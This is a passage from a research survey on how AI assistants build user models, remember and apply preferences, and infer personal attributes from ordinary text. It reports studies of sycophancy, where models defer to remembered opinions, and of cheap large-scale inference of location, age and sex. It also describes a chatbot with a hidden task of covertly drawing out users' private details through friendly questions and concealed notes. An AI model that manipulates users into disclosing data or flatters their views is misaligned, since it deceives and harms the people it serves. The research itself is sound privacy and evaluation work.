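Prompted extraction treats each chunk of text separately, but people's circumstances change and later evidence can contradict earlier evidence. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that keeps revising its conclusions. It takes in a stream of observations, which can be screenshots, notifications, emails or any other material a model can read. It produces a list of propositions, which are plain-language statements about the user, each with a confidence score.

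The system processes each new observation in steps:

1. An audit step asks whether the user would expect the system to record this information, and blocks items such as a banking password.
2. A language model explains what the observation suggests about the user, writes one or more propositions and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10. It also gives each proposition a decay score, so that "is debugging a memory leak" can lose relevance sooner than "is a PhD student".
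3. A search finds older propositions on the same subject, and a model labels each as identical, similar or unrelated.
4. The model rewrites related propositions together, with new confidence scores. Contradictory evidence can lower a score, and the system by default hides propositions that reach zero but does not delete them.

In one of the paper's examples, the system first infers "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", at confidence 6. It then detects the user messaging ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, also at confidence 6. It combines the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", at confidence 10. The paper presents this as revision working properly, and the first author admits to the habit. But two observations are weak evidence for "regularly", and full confidence rules out other explanations, such as that the user was planning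 a party.

In the main test, 18 people let the system read their last 200 emails, and each judged ten of its propositions. They rated 76% as accurate, compared with 74% for a version that could neither search older propositions nor revise them, so these steps did little for accuracy. Versions differed more in how closely their stated confidence matched the outcomes. On the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the two, lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for a version that revised without searching.

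The improvement is large, but the weaker version did worse than stating 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Stating 76% for every proposition would have scored 0.18, so the full system's confidence scores were only slightly more informative than its average accuracy. They were most useful at the top of the scale, where participants rated every proposition with confidence 10 as correct. However, the sample was small and most participants came from one academic institution, so this result cannot show that a confidence score of 10 is always reliable.

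The method was designed for a person's whole computer, but it also works on chat logs. Monteiro and colleagues based their inference tool on it and linked each inference to the messages behind it, so users can see where a wrong conclusion came from. Awkwardly, the audit step uses information the system already holds about the user to decide what to leave out. In the paper's example, it blocks a professor's banking details partly because the system has recorded that he discusses money only with his spouse.

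### Training a model to keep a short memory

Both of these methods rely on a general-purpose model's judgement about what to write down. Jiang and colleagues instead trained a model on whether its notes turned out to be useful. They divided each history of up to 32,000 tokens into chunks of at most 5,000, and the model read them in order. At each step it received one chunk, Cᵢ, and its previous memory, Mᵢ₋₁, and wrote a new memory of at most 2,048 tokens. After eight updates it answered a question, q, with only the final memory to go on:

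Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁), and then ŷ = f(M₈, q)

Here f is the same language model throughout, and ŷ is its answer. The model could not see the question while writing, so it had to anticipate what would matter. The reward depended only on the final answer. For each training question the model made eight attempts, and a method called GRPO made the more successful attempts more likely. All the updates in an attempt shared its reward, so training could penalize a good note for a later mistake.

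This method needs far more data than the others, but only for training, before anyone uses it. The training set had 18,000 questions about invented people. Four-fifths were multiple-choice, which made the answers easy to check, and GPT-5 graded answers to the rest. The trained model had only 4 billion parameters, yet it outscored GPT-5 on the benchmark while answering from a memory one-sixteenth the length of the history. It still had to read the whole history once to write that memory, so the memory saves more reading as the model answers more questions.

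Each new memory replaces the old one, so the model cannot recover a detail it dropped, and an early misreading can persist after the messages that would correct it are gone. GPT-5 generated and checked the training data, and a model trained on simulated users can learn habits that real people do not share.

The reward also affects privacy because it encourages a model that does not know the next question to keep anything that might help with it. One published memory, for example, combines an interest in cooking and photography with a seasonal pollen allergy. The dataset does include requests to forget things, as well as details such as phone numbers that a responsible model should not use. Apart from these cases, only the length limit pushes the model to leave anything out.

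### Personal reward models

A different approach learns from choices and never describes the user in words. Developers commonly train assistants with a reward model, which gives each answer a score. To fit it, they show people pairs of answers and record which one each person prefers. The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into probabilities. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

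Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, and a larger gap gives a more confident prediction. An ordinary reward model uses the same r for everyone. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates the drawback with one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. The model averages their choices, gives both answers nearly the same score and suits neither user.

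Training a separate reward model for each person would take thousands of comparisons. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, avoid this by splitting the score into a shared part and a personal part:

rᵤ(x, y) = wᵤ · φ(x, y)

The function φ rates an answer on a few dimensions that the system has learned from many people, and wᵤ is a short list of weights for user u. Suppose the dimensions are brevity and formality, and a user's weights are 1.0 and 0.2. A short, casual answer with ratings (1, −1) scores 0.8, and a long, formal one with ratings (−1, 1) scores −0.8. The gap is 1.6, so the model predicts that the user will choose the short answer 83% of the time. For a new user, the system keeps φ fixed and finds the weights that best fit a few of that user's choices.

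Shenfeld and colleagues found that using more than six dimensions brought little improvement. At each step, their system shows the user a pair for which the predicted choice is most uncertain. With this method, 15 answers were as informative as more than 40 answers about random pairs. In a test with 28 volunteers, after 15 comparisons each, they preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

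This result shows that people liked the adjusted answers, but the adjustments may not have been personal. If most volunteers liked shorter answers, for example, the same adjustment would have pleased most of them. A better test would give each person answers fitted to someone else. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for predicted choices on two large collections of human judgements, PRISM and Community Alignment. A user's own weights predicted their choices no better than a random other user's. Learning one shared direction for the whole population improved accuracy by about three percentage points on Community Alignment, and adding personal weights gave no measurable further gain. For new users with only five comparisons, personal weights made predictions about one percentage point less accurate,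 because they fitted noise.

The method can find individual differences when they are strong enough. In a test with simulated users designed to have conflicting tastes, a user's own weights outperformed another user's by 40 points. The method also recovered an artificial preference that the researchers planted in the PRISM data. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be weaker, or may take a form that their model cannot represent.

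Eldagla and colleagues also found a serious fault in earlier evidence from Bose and colleagues, who had reported 71% accuracy for new PRISM users with about four comparisons each. In Bose and colleagues' released code, preferred answers appeared as ordinary text while rejected ones had brackets and quotation marks around them, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. After Eldagla's team corrected this, accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model.

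A newer method does somewhat better. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a large pool of unrated answers. The system predicts how a given user would judge each one and trains on the predictions it is most confident about. With 12 comparisons from each new user of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, it reached 81.0% accuracy, against 78.1% for a single shared model. Part of this gain may come from the extra answers, which the shared model did not receive.

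These results suggest that a provider can learn little from a dozen comparisons about how a real person's taste in answers differs from everyone else's. A chat history also contains many requests but few cases where the user saw two answers and chose one, so the provider has to ask for comparisons or treat other behaviour as a substitute. The resulting weights are harder for users to check than a written fact such as "is learning French", because few people could say whether their third weight should be 0.4.

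### Asking instead of guessing

When an assistant is unsure, a question is worth asking if the expected improvement in the assistant's answer outweighs the user's trouble in reading and replying. In the dinner example, a truthful reply would let the assistant offer the pork stew to those who would enjoy it and chicken to everyone else, for an expected value of 10(1 − p) + 8p. When p is 0.29, this is 9.4, compared with 8 for serving chicken without asking, so the question is worth 1.4 points. When p is 0.82, it is worth less than 0.4. If the trouble of reading and replying is equivalent to losing 1 point, the assistant should ask in the first case and suggest chicken without asking in the second.

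*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on telling real changes of preference from planted memories, derives a simpler rule: the assistant should ask when the probability of a wrong guess is greater than the penalty for asking plus the probability of a wrong reply. With a penalty of 0.10 and a 5% chance of a wrong reply, the assistant would ask even at 0.82, because its best guess is wrong 18% of the time, which is above the 15% threshold. The dinner calculation gives a different answer because serving chicken to someone who would have liked pork loses only 2 points, whereas the simpler rule treats all mistakes as equally bad.

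Real requests have too many possible meanings for such a simple calculation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose several possible meanings and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. The model then simulates the user's reply to a possible question under each meaning and estimates how much the reply would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of acting now.

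On a set of household tasks, this approach satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a version that always asked. When users could easily correct a bad answer, the system often acted without asking, since a correction would be as informative as a reply. Language models simulated the users in these tests, so the results do not reflect the fatigue that real users may feel when answering questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) addresses this fatigue by training assistants to work within the effort that a user chooses to spend.

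An assistant's questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before answering. Each participant received three answers, two of which broke a requirement.

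People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones. They were most likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about. For example, an answer could arrange for someone to install the lock, as the user had just requested, but schedule the visit after the deadline.

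## How well assistants infer and apply preferences

Suppose a user asks an assistant to polish an email that mentions sneezing a lot and meeting at a tea house instead of the park. Weeks later, the user asks for help planning a spring picnic. To answer well, the assistant has to recall the email, infer a pollen allergy that neither message names, and account for it in the plan without a reminder.

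Adaptation accuracy is how often an assistant's answers reflect the user's real preferences. It depends on how well the assistant recalls preferences, infers them, and applies them without being asked. Most tests focus on one of these skills, and scores vary widely.

### Recalling what the user said

The usual test of recall is LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. The best systems now answer nearly all of them correctly. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.60%, against 94.87% for the next-best system, a gap of fewer than four questions. Eight language models scored between 92.20% and 95.60% with the same memory software, so the choice of model made little difference. *MemStrata* (2026) reached 95% with Qwen 3.8 27B running locally.

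Scores are much lower with lighter models that answer without reasoning first. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored 58% with one such model and 66% with another. The second model scored 67% when it read the whole history instead, so the memory system did not improve its accuracy.

LongMemEval mostly covers facts that came up in the conversation, and the assistant can tell from its questions what to look for. When a user asks for help planning a picnic, the assistant has to work out for itself which earlier details are relevant.

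### Inferring what the user did not say

PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, focuses on inferring preferences. They turned each of more than 20,000 preferences into a conversation of two to six turns. They joined the conversations into histories of up to 32,000 tokens per user, then added unrelated coding and maths conversations to reach 128,000. Each multiple-choice question has four reasonable answers, only one of which suits the user. About 70% of the generated questions failed the quality checks, which removed any that a model could answer without the history.

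The paper's abstract gives scores of 37–48% for OpenAI's 2025 models, while its results section gives 40–55% for versions of GPT-5. GPT-5-Chat did about as well when it wrote its own answers (46.2%) as when it chose from a list (45.6%), so the multiple-choice format does not explain the low scores. The small model that Jiang and colleagues trained to keep a short memory did better, scoring 55.2% on multiple choice and 60.7% on written answers.

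Assistants have even more trouble with preferences that change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated six months of conversation for each of 360 users, with about 163,000 tokens per history. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to want direct frameworks, but never says so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, one of the five possible answers matches her old preference.

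Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history, so a model that ignores the history and picks the most plausible answer will usually be wrong.

The answers marked correct are also open to some doubt. A new chief executive might want direct frameworks or might value Socratic discussion more than ever, and the data generator chose one. Some histories contain later clues to the new preference, but others may not contain enough to infer it. A more reliable result is that all 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers.

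Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks to make the rate of change realistic. About 17.5% of participants' planned life events, such as a new experience, were followed by large changes in two to five of the six preferences they had linked to the event. An assistant that never revises its notes will therefore be wrong fairly often, though most events leave preferences largely unchanged.

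### Acting on a preference without a reminder

In PrefEval, a benchmark introduced in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), a user expresses a preference and later asks a question whose answer should reflect it. A language model judges the answers and, as *From Volume to Value* (2026) explains, distinguishes among those that overlook the preference, invent a different one, or acknowledge the right one and then contradict it. In the 2025 paper, accuracy fell below 10% in conversations of more than ten turns unless the prompt included help such as a reminder. *REAR* (2026) still found substantially lower performance on PrefEval's implicit preferences than on the benchmark's other two sets of questions.

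A wrong answer on PrefEval could mean that the model forgot the preference or that it remembered but failed to use it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, distinguished these cases by testing the same preference twice, in separate sessions. For a pollen allergy, the recall question is "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and the behaviour test asks for a picnic location and packing list. They tested 1,000 preferences from PersonaMem-v2 on 16 systems, and wrote each preference into the history in three ways. These are the results for two models that read the entire history:

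| How the preference appeared | GPT-4o recalled it | GPT-4o acted on it | Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled it | Gemini 3.1 Flash acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 99.0% | 37.7% | 99.5% | 71.9% |
| Mentioned in passing during another task | 37.2% | 22.7% | 56.1% | 37.6% |
| Implied by a conversation on related topics | 60.7% | 27.4% | 80.9% | 50.8% |

Both models almost always recalled a direct statement, but GPT-4o acted on it just over a third of the time. Details mentioned in passing were the hardest to recall, even harder than preferences the user only implied. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because an implied preference comes from a whole conversation about related matters, while a detail in an email is never the focus.

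The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. Across the memory systems, the share was lowest for health preferences, where ignoring one can do the most harm. These figures may be somewhat too low, because an answer passed only if it reflected the preference better than the same model's answer without memory. For example, if a model recommends antihistamines in every picnic plan, remembering a user's allergy would leave little room to improve its answer.

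Feng and colleagues also examined 722 cases in which Mem0, a system that extracts short facts from conversations, passed the recall test but failed the behaviour test. When they gave the model the original conversation, 31% of the failures disappeared, so in those cases the system had not retrieved the right passage. Another 53% disappeared only when they stated the preference plainly, which means the model had not understood the passage. The remaining 16% persisted even then. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is weak by current standards, so a newer one would probably misunderstand fewer passages.

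### Real conversations and human judges

Most of these tests use invented users, whose conversations are tidier than real ones. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* compared invented conversations with 550 real ones from 50 people. Annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the extracted attributes when the conversations were real. The annotators were judging strangers, so the study does not show whether people would agree with what a model extracts from their own chats. The closest evidence is from the email test of general user models, where people accepted about three-quarters of the statements about themselves.

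The study also examined whether an attribute should affect the answer to a new request. Human annotators selected about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while five language models selected 40–60%. For example, a small Qwen model selected "the user is creative" for a simple factual question because the explanation could be connected to creative processes. After this model was trained on human judgements, people agreed with 61% of its selections, up from 27%.

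Even when models received only attributes that most annotators considered relevant, people rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as no better than a generic one. This figure includes ties, so it does not mean that personalisation usually made answers worse. The best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only slightly above neutral on average.

Language models gave the personalised answers higher ratings than people did. Several favoured answers that openly mentioned the user's attributes, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", whereas this made almost no difference to people's ratings. A developer who relies on these models to judge answers could end up training an assistant to show that it remembers the user, without making its answers more useful.

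### Irrelevant memories and remembered opinions

Over-personalisation means using remembered information when it is irrelevant or unwelcome, or when it makes the answer worse. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user asks for audio to fall asleep to, and the memory system retrieves a preference for music with a strong rhythm. The preference is similar in topic to the request, but music with a strong rhythm is the wrong choice for falling asleep.

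*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two forms of over-personalisation. In the first, a memory from one part of a user's life affects an answer about another, as when memories of their schooling shape a reply about health. The second is sycophancy, where a model agrees with the user when it should give an objective answer. For example, a user who once said that gold never loses value might now ask a neutral question about savings. A third set of questions checks whether models use helpful memories. The table gives failure rates for five of the models.

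| Model | Irrelevant memory affected the answer | Deferred to a remembered opinion or trait | Failed to use a helpful memory fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |

The median failure rate was 53% for irrelevant memories and about 97% for sycophancy. These rates don't show how often ordinary users run into the problem, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. They consider the sycophancy cases close to ordinary use, but they found those cases with the same kind of search.

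Replacing the memories with those from other test cases cut the rate of irrelevant intrusions by a factor of 2 to 12, and sycophancy fell substantially when the model had no memories. GPT-4o had a low intrusion rate, but it failed to make full use of helpful memories in more than half of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly all the helpful memories and still ignored most of the irrelevant ones.

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, grouped memories under headings such as health, finance and family. Across seven models, this reduced intrusions by an average of 8.8 percentage points, but sycophancy remained at about 95%. This makes sense, because a user's opinion about gold would be filed under finance, the same heading the model would use for a question about savings.

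### The right preference in the wrong situation

A preference can be relevant to the user and unsuitable for the reader. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, had models write formal messages, such as a loan application, for users who liked jokes, emojis or a nickname in their own chats. One application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" The researchers measured two rates:

- The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model applied anyway.
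- The appropriate application rate is the share of suitable preferences that it applied.

Gemini 3 Pro applied 86% of the unsuitable preferences and 89% of the suitable ones, so it barely distinguished between them. GPT-5.2 did better, applying 41% of the unsuitable preferences and 87% of the suitable ones. All ten models could list every preference when asked, so forgetting did not cause these errors. Reasoning before answering made models apply more preferences of both kinds.

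Instructing the models to use only preferences that suited the task cut Gemini's misapplication rate from 86% to 13%, while its appropriate application rate fell only from 89% to 85%. GPT-5.2's misapplication rate fell to 22%. Yoon and colleagues emphasise that the instruction does not solve the problem, but Gemini's large improvement suggests that it could already identify unsuitable preferences and had applied them as if they were required. The cases were also clear, since the researchers kept only preferences on which three annotators agreed.

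Subtler situations are difficult even for much newer models. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) pairs situations in which the user makes the same request but should get different answers. In one pair, someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In the first, they have plenty of credit on their wristband, and in the second, they can afford only coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly both times from a list of replies. But when it wrote its own answer to the second, it began "Skip the urn" and suggested going to another shop later.

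Across eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, models got both written answers right in only 3.6–18.3% of pairs and used the preference both times in 71–92%. A stricter instruction reduced mistakes when models chose from a list, but they continued to overuse preferences in their own writing. The scoring is harsh in one respect, because Lu and colleagues excluded answers that offered alternatives without choosing, such as one drink if the user is alone and another with company. Many people would find such an answer useful.

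### How a profile changes judgements about other people

Memory can also affect answers that have nothing to do with the user. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with and without a user profile in memory. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the correct answer is that he feels joy. In the paper's illustration, the answer changes to pride when the user is privileged and to relief when the user is disadvantaged, although the question isn't about the user.

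Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% with privileged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. Adding a profile changed scores significantly for 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. The researchers removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on the person, which left only 33, so Claude's drop amounts to about four questions. The gap between privileged and disadvantaged users was smaller, at one to five points in most of the models where it was significant. All of these models are now old, but the finding is a concern for any product that includes a profile in every chat, because the user cannot see what the answer would have been without it.

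### Which uses of memory people like

The person whose memories a personalised answer uses is the best judge of it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people built memory profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and recent experiences. For queries they had really asked, a model wrote one answer using nine retrieved memories and one using none. The participants chose the answer they would rather receive.

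| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly improves the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Whether people preferred answers with memory also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, they preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it by 60% to 31%. For these comparisons, the researchers picked the 15 of each person's 100 queries where memory changed the answer most. For many ordinary queries, the two answers might be nearly the same.

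To find out what people liked, the researchers had a language model study some of the choices and propose criteria that could explain them. In one run, the model proposed 12 criteria, such as how relevant the memories were and how long each answer was. The researchers then fitted one set of weights on these criteria for everyone to predict which answer someone would prefer, using the same kind of formula as the personal reward models.

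Based on the weights, the odds that someone preferred the answer with memory rose by a factor of about 1.5 for each increase of one standard deviation in the relevance of the memories, and by a factor of 1.4 for the same increase in personal assumptions that the memories justified. Assuming more about the user than the query supported reduced the odds by about a fifth.

Formatting had an even larger effect. Extra headings multiplied the odds that people preferred an answer by 1.9, and extra length multiplied them by 1.8, so people may have seemed to prefer memory partly because they preferred longer, better-organised answers. On 291 pairs where people had a clear preference, the formula was 72.8% accurate at predicting the choices of people it had not been fitted to, compared with 67.0% without the memory features. Always choosing the answer without memory would have been right 55.0% of the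 time.

### What a longer history adds

Assistants need some conversation history. Without any, the models in Feng and colleagues' study answered fewer than 3% of the recall questions correctly. More text helps only if it contains evidence about the preference in question, and can otherwise make performance worse. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models followed preferences less well as the context grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. At a fixed context length, they did worse when more unrelated conversations came between the clue and the question.

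Removing unrelated text does not necessarily improve inference. Jiang and colleagues found no significant gain when they cut histories from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by leaving out coding and maths. Their model with a 2,048-token memory scored 55.2%, compared with 53.8% for a version trained to read all 32,000 tokens.

None of these comparisons shows how accuracy grows as a user gives more clues to the same preference, which happens in longer real-life histories. Feng and colleagues, for example, put each preference in a single passage. These studies therefore don't show whether a year of chats is much more useful than a month.

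When a user's preferences have changed, a model may need to be told about the change rather than given more text. Li and colleagues found that two of the newest models scored no higher with only the relevant conversations than with the full six months. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. An assistant could often get that sentence by asking the user.

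## How language models infer personal attributes from ordinary text

Assistants often misjudge what users want, but they can have less trouble inferring users' personal attributes. For example, a language model may be able to infer a writer's home city from a complaint about traffic. Researchers first measured this ability on public Reddit comments and have since tested it on complete ChatGPT histories.

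### From a hook turn to Melbourne

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a commenter who always gets stuck at a nasty intersection on the way to work, waiting for a "hook turn". Drivers make this right turn from the left-hand side of the road, and it is particularly associated with Melbourne. GPT-4 names Melbourne as the commenter's location based on the comment.

The comment never mentions a city, but the model has learned from its training text to link hook turns with Melbourne, and the word "commute" suggests that the writer lives there. A person who had never heard of a hook turn could look it up, but would first have to notice that it was worth looking up.

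Staab and colleagues wrote other examples that resemble real comments:

- Someone from Ohio remembers watching the 1969 moon landing while in first grade. American first-graders are about six, so the writer was about 60 in 2023.
- A Swiss student had to complete "RS" before university. This is the army's recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so the writer is probably male.
- A commenter complains about behaviour in hawker centres and ends sentences with "la" and "leh", which points to Singapore.

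In the study's notation, an attack is a single call to a model:

M(P(t)) = {(a₁, v₁), …, (aₖ, vₖ)}

Here t is the person's text, P adds a fixed set of instructions to it, and M is the model. The output is a list of attributes and values, such as (location, Melbourne). The attacker doesn't need training data or specialist knowledge, such as expertise in Australian traffic law.

Most cues are much weaker than a hook turn, but several together can be strong evidence. Suppose that 1% of users are nurses, and that a user mentions night shifts, sore feet and a drug dose in three separate chats. If each remark is five times as likely from a nurse as from anyone else, and the remarks are otherwise independent, the probability that this user is a nurse rises from 1% to 56%. Deleting one of the three messages would lower it only to 20%. A filter that checks messages one at a time could pass all three,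 because each is weak evidence on its own.

Staab and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 had learned such statistics by giving it facts from US census records instead of writing. For each of 1,000 foreign-born residents of New York, GPT-4 received a few facts, such as area and income, and had to guess another, such as place of birth. For place of birth, income and gender, it came close to a conventional classifier trained on about 100,000 records from the same dataset.

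### Inference and memorisation

Earlier privacy research on language models mostly studied memorisation, where a model repeats text from its training data. Models can also infer personal attributes from any text in the prompt, including a message written this morning, so keeping a person's data out of training does not prevent inference.

A model may have seen old public comments in training, so when it is tested on them, it can be hard to tell whether it is inferring a writer's attributes or remembering them. To check for memorization, Staab and colleagues took 720 of the longer comments in their dataset, gave the models the beginning of each, and compared the continuations with the real endings. The close matches were two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses, a calculation, a paragraph of law and a meme. They could not run this check on Anthropic's models. The check would also miss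 looser forms of memory, such as a general impression of a frequent poster, but the models' later success with invented people shows that they do not need to have seen a person before to infer that person's attributes.

### The Reddit study

Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They used only forums where personal attributes were likely to come up. Team members read each profile and recorded whichever of eight attributes they could infer, rating how hard each was to infer and how certain they were. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" about.

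Nine models then gave up to three guesses for each attribute. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its guesses matched 95.2% of the time. The table shows GPT-4's first-guess accuracy and its results on SynthPAI, a later test with invented users.

| Attribute | Real Reddit profiles | Invented profiles (SynthPAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% |
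| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% |

The 85.5% is how often GPT-4 matched labels assigned by human annotators, not the share of people's attributes it can find. The labels cover about a quarter of the 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 people), because the annotators could not work out the rest with enough confidence. Nobody checked the labels with the people who wrote the comments, so the study shows only that GPT-4 reached nearly the same conclusions as a careful human reader.

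GPT-4's result is still impressive because the human annotators could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine. They needed the forum's name, such as that of a Houston forum, to assign 51 of the labels, and GPT-4 inferred many of these from the text alone. When two annotators labelled the same profiles, they agreed on about 90% of the attributes, and GPT-4 matched 92.7% of the labels they agreed on.

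The difference in cost may matter more than the accuracy. Two people spent a week labelling the profiles, a total of 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. It was roughly 240 times faster, partly because the script ran eight requests at once. At under four cents a profile, an attacker with a leaked database has little reason to limit the search to a few interesting people.

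The models' safety training did little to stop them from inferring personal attributes. Google's models refused 10.7% of the requests, apparently often because a comment mentioned a sensitive subject such as domestic violence. Anthropic's models refused 2.8%, and Meta's refused none.

### A chatbot that asks the questions

A chatbot can also draw out personal information through its questions. Staab and colleagues describe a system with a public task, such as being good company, and a hidden task, such as learning the user's age, sex and location. In each round, the chatbot writes notes that the user can't see about what it has learned, then replies with an invented story about itself and a related question. Questions about local beer or childhood memories seem friendly but can reveal a lot about the user.

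Testing a chatbot's ability to infer personal attributes on real people would have been ethically difficult, so GPT-4 played both the chatbot and 20 invented users in 224 conversations. The chatbot correctly inferred 60.3% of locations, 49.6% of ages and 67.9% of sexes. The location result is the most striking because there are so many possible answers, whereas guessing would get about half of the sexes right. The simulated users were instructed to avoid stating private facts, but also to give specific answers that strongly reflected their profiles. Real people, without these instructions, could be more guarded or much more open.

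### What remains after removing names and places

A common precaution is to delete identifying details before sharing text. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool from Microsoft that finds and masks places, people, organisations, dates, ages and amounts of money. After masking, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring the commenters' locations fell from about 86% to about 55%.

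The tool worked best on comments that stated an attribute outright, where inference accuracy across the attributes it covered fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. For attributes that took moderate reasoning to infer, accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%. On the hardest examples it fell by 7.7 percentage points, but there were only 13 of these, so this was a difference of one answer. A tool that looks for place names would leave "hook turn" in the text because it is not a place name, so a defence has to deal with what the remaining words imply.

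### SynthPAI and later tests

Staab and colleagues did not publish the Reddit profiles because doing so would have exposed the people in them. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) built a public substitute, SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. They created 300 invented people and had language models play them in 103 comment threads, instructing the models to let each person's background show without stating it. The models wrote 7,823 comments, and 40 volunteers who tried to distinguish these from real comments were right 51.9% of the time.

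The researchers tested 18 models on SynthPAI. GPT-4 again did best, at 76%, with Claude 3 Opus close behind. Scores were about ten points lower than on Reddit, partly because real people sometimes state their location or age directly. After anonymisation, GPT-4 could still infer about half of the locations.

SynthPAI supports the earlier findings, but it also has weaknesses. The researchers kept a label only if a human reviewer had correctly inferred the attribute, so the test again leaves out attributes that a reader could not infer. Language models wrote the comments, and they may portray a plumber or a 60-year-old in stereotyped ways that another model can easily recognise. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that SynthPAI's users have shorter histories and much shorter posts than real Reddit users.

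*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models generally infer attributes better than smaller ones from the same family. Size is a poor guide across families, as Google's Gemma 4 12B outperformed the larger Qwen3 14B. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), one model analysed the text of an invented profile, another analysed its images and a third combined their conclusions. The systems were faster and more accurate on these profiles than human judges.

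*GraphProfiler* (2026) checks inferences against what users reported about themselves, which is a better standard than annotators' conclusions. It takes the age and sex of 208 real Reddit users from tags they had attached to their own names, and it leaves out comments that state these facts directly. It also tests on SynthPAI and compares its results with those of the method from the 2023 Reddit study. All of these tests use GPT-4o, an old model by September 2026, so published accuracy figures may understate what the best current models can do.

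### A thousand ChatGPT histories

Results from Reddit might not carry over to conversations with an assistant, because people write Reddit comments for strangers but write to an assistant in private, for help, and over many months. The fullest test on real chats uses ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected from volunteers, who also described themselves in a survey. The main analysis covers 1,057 people: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan.

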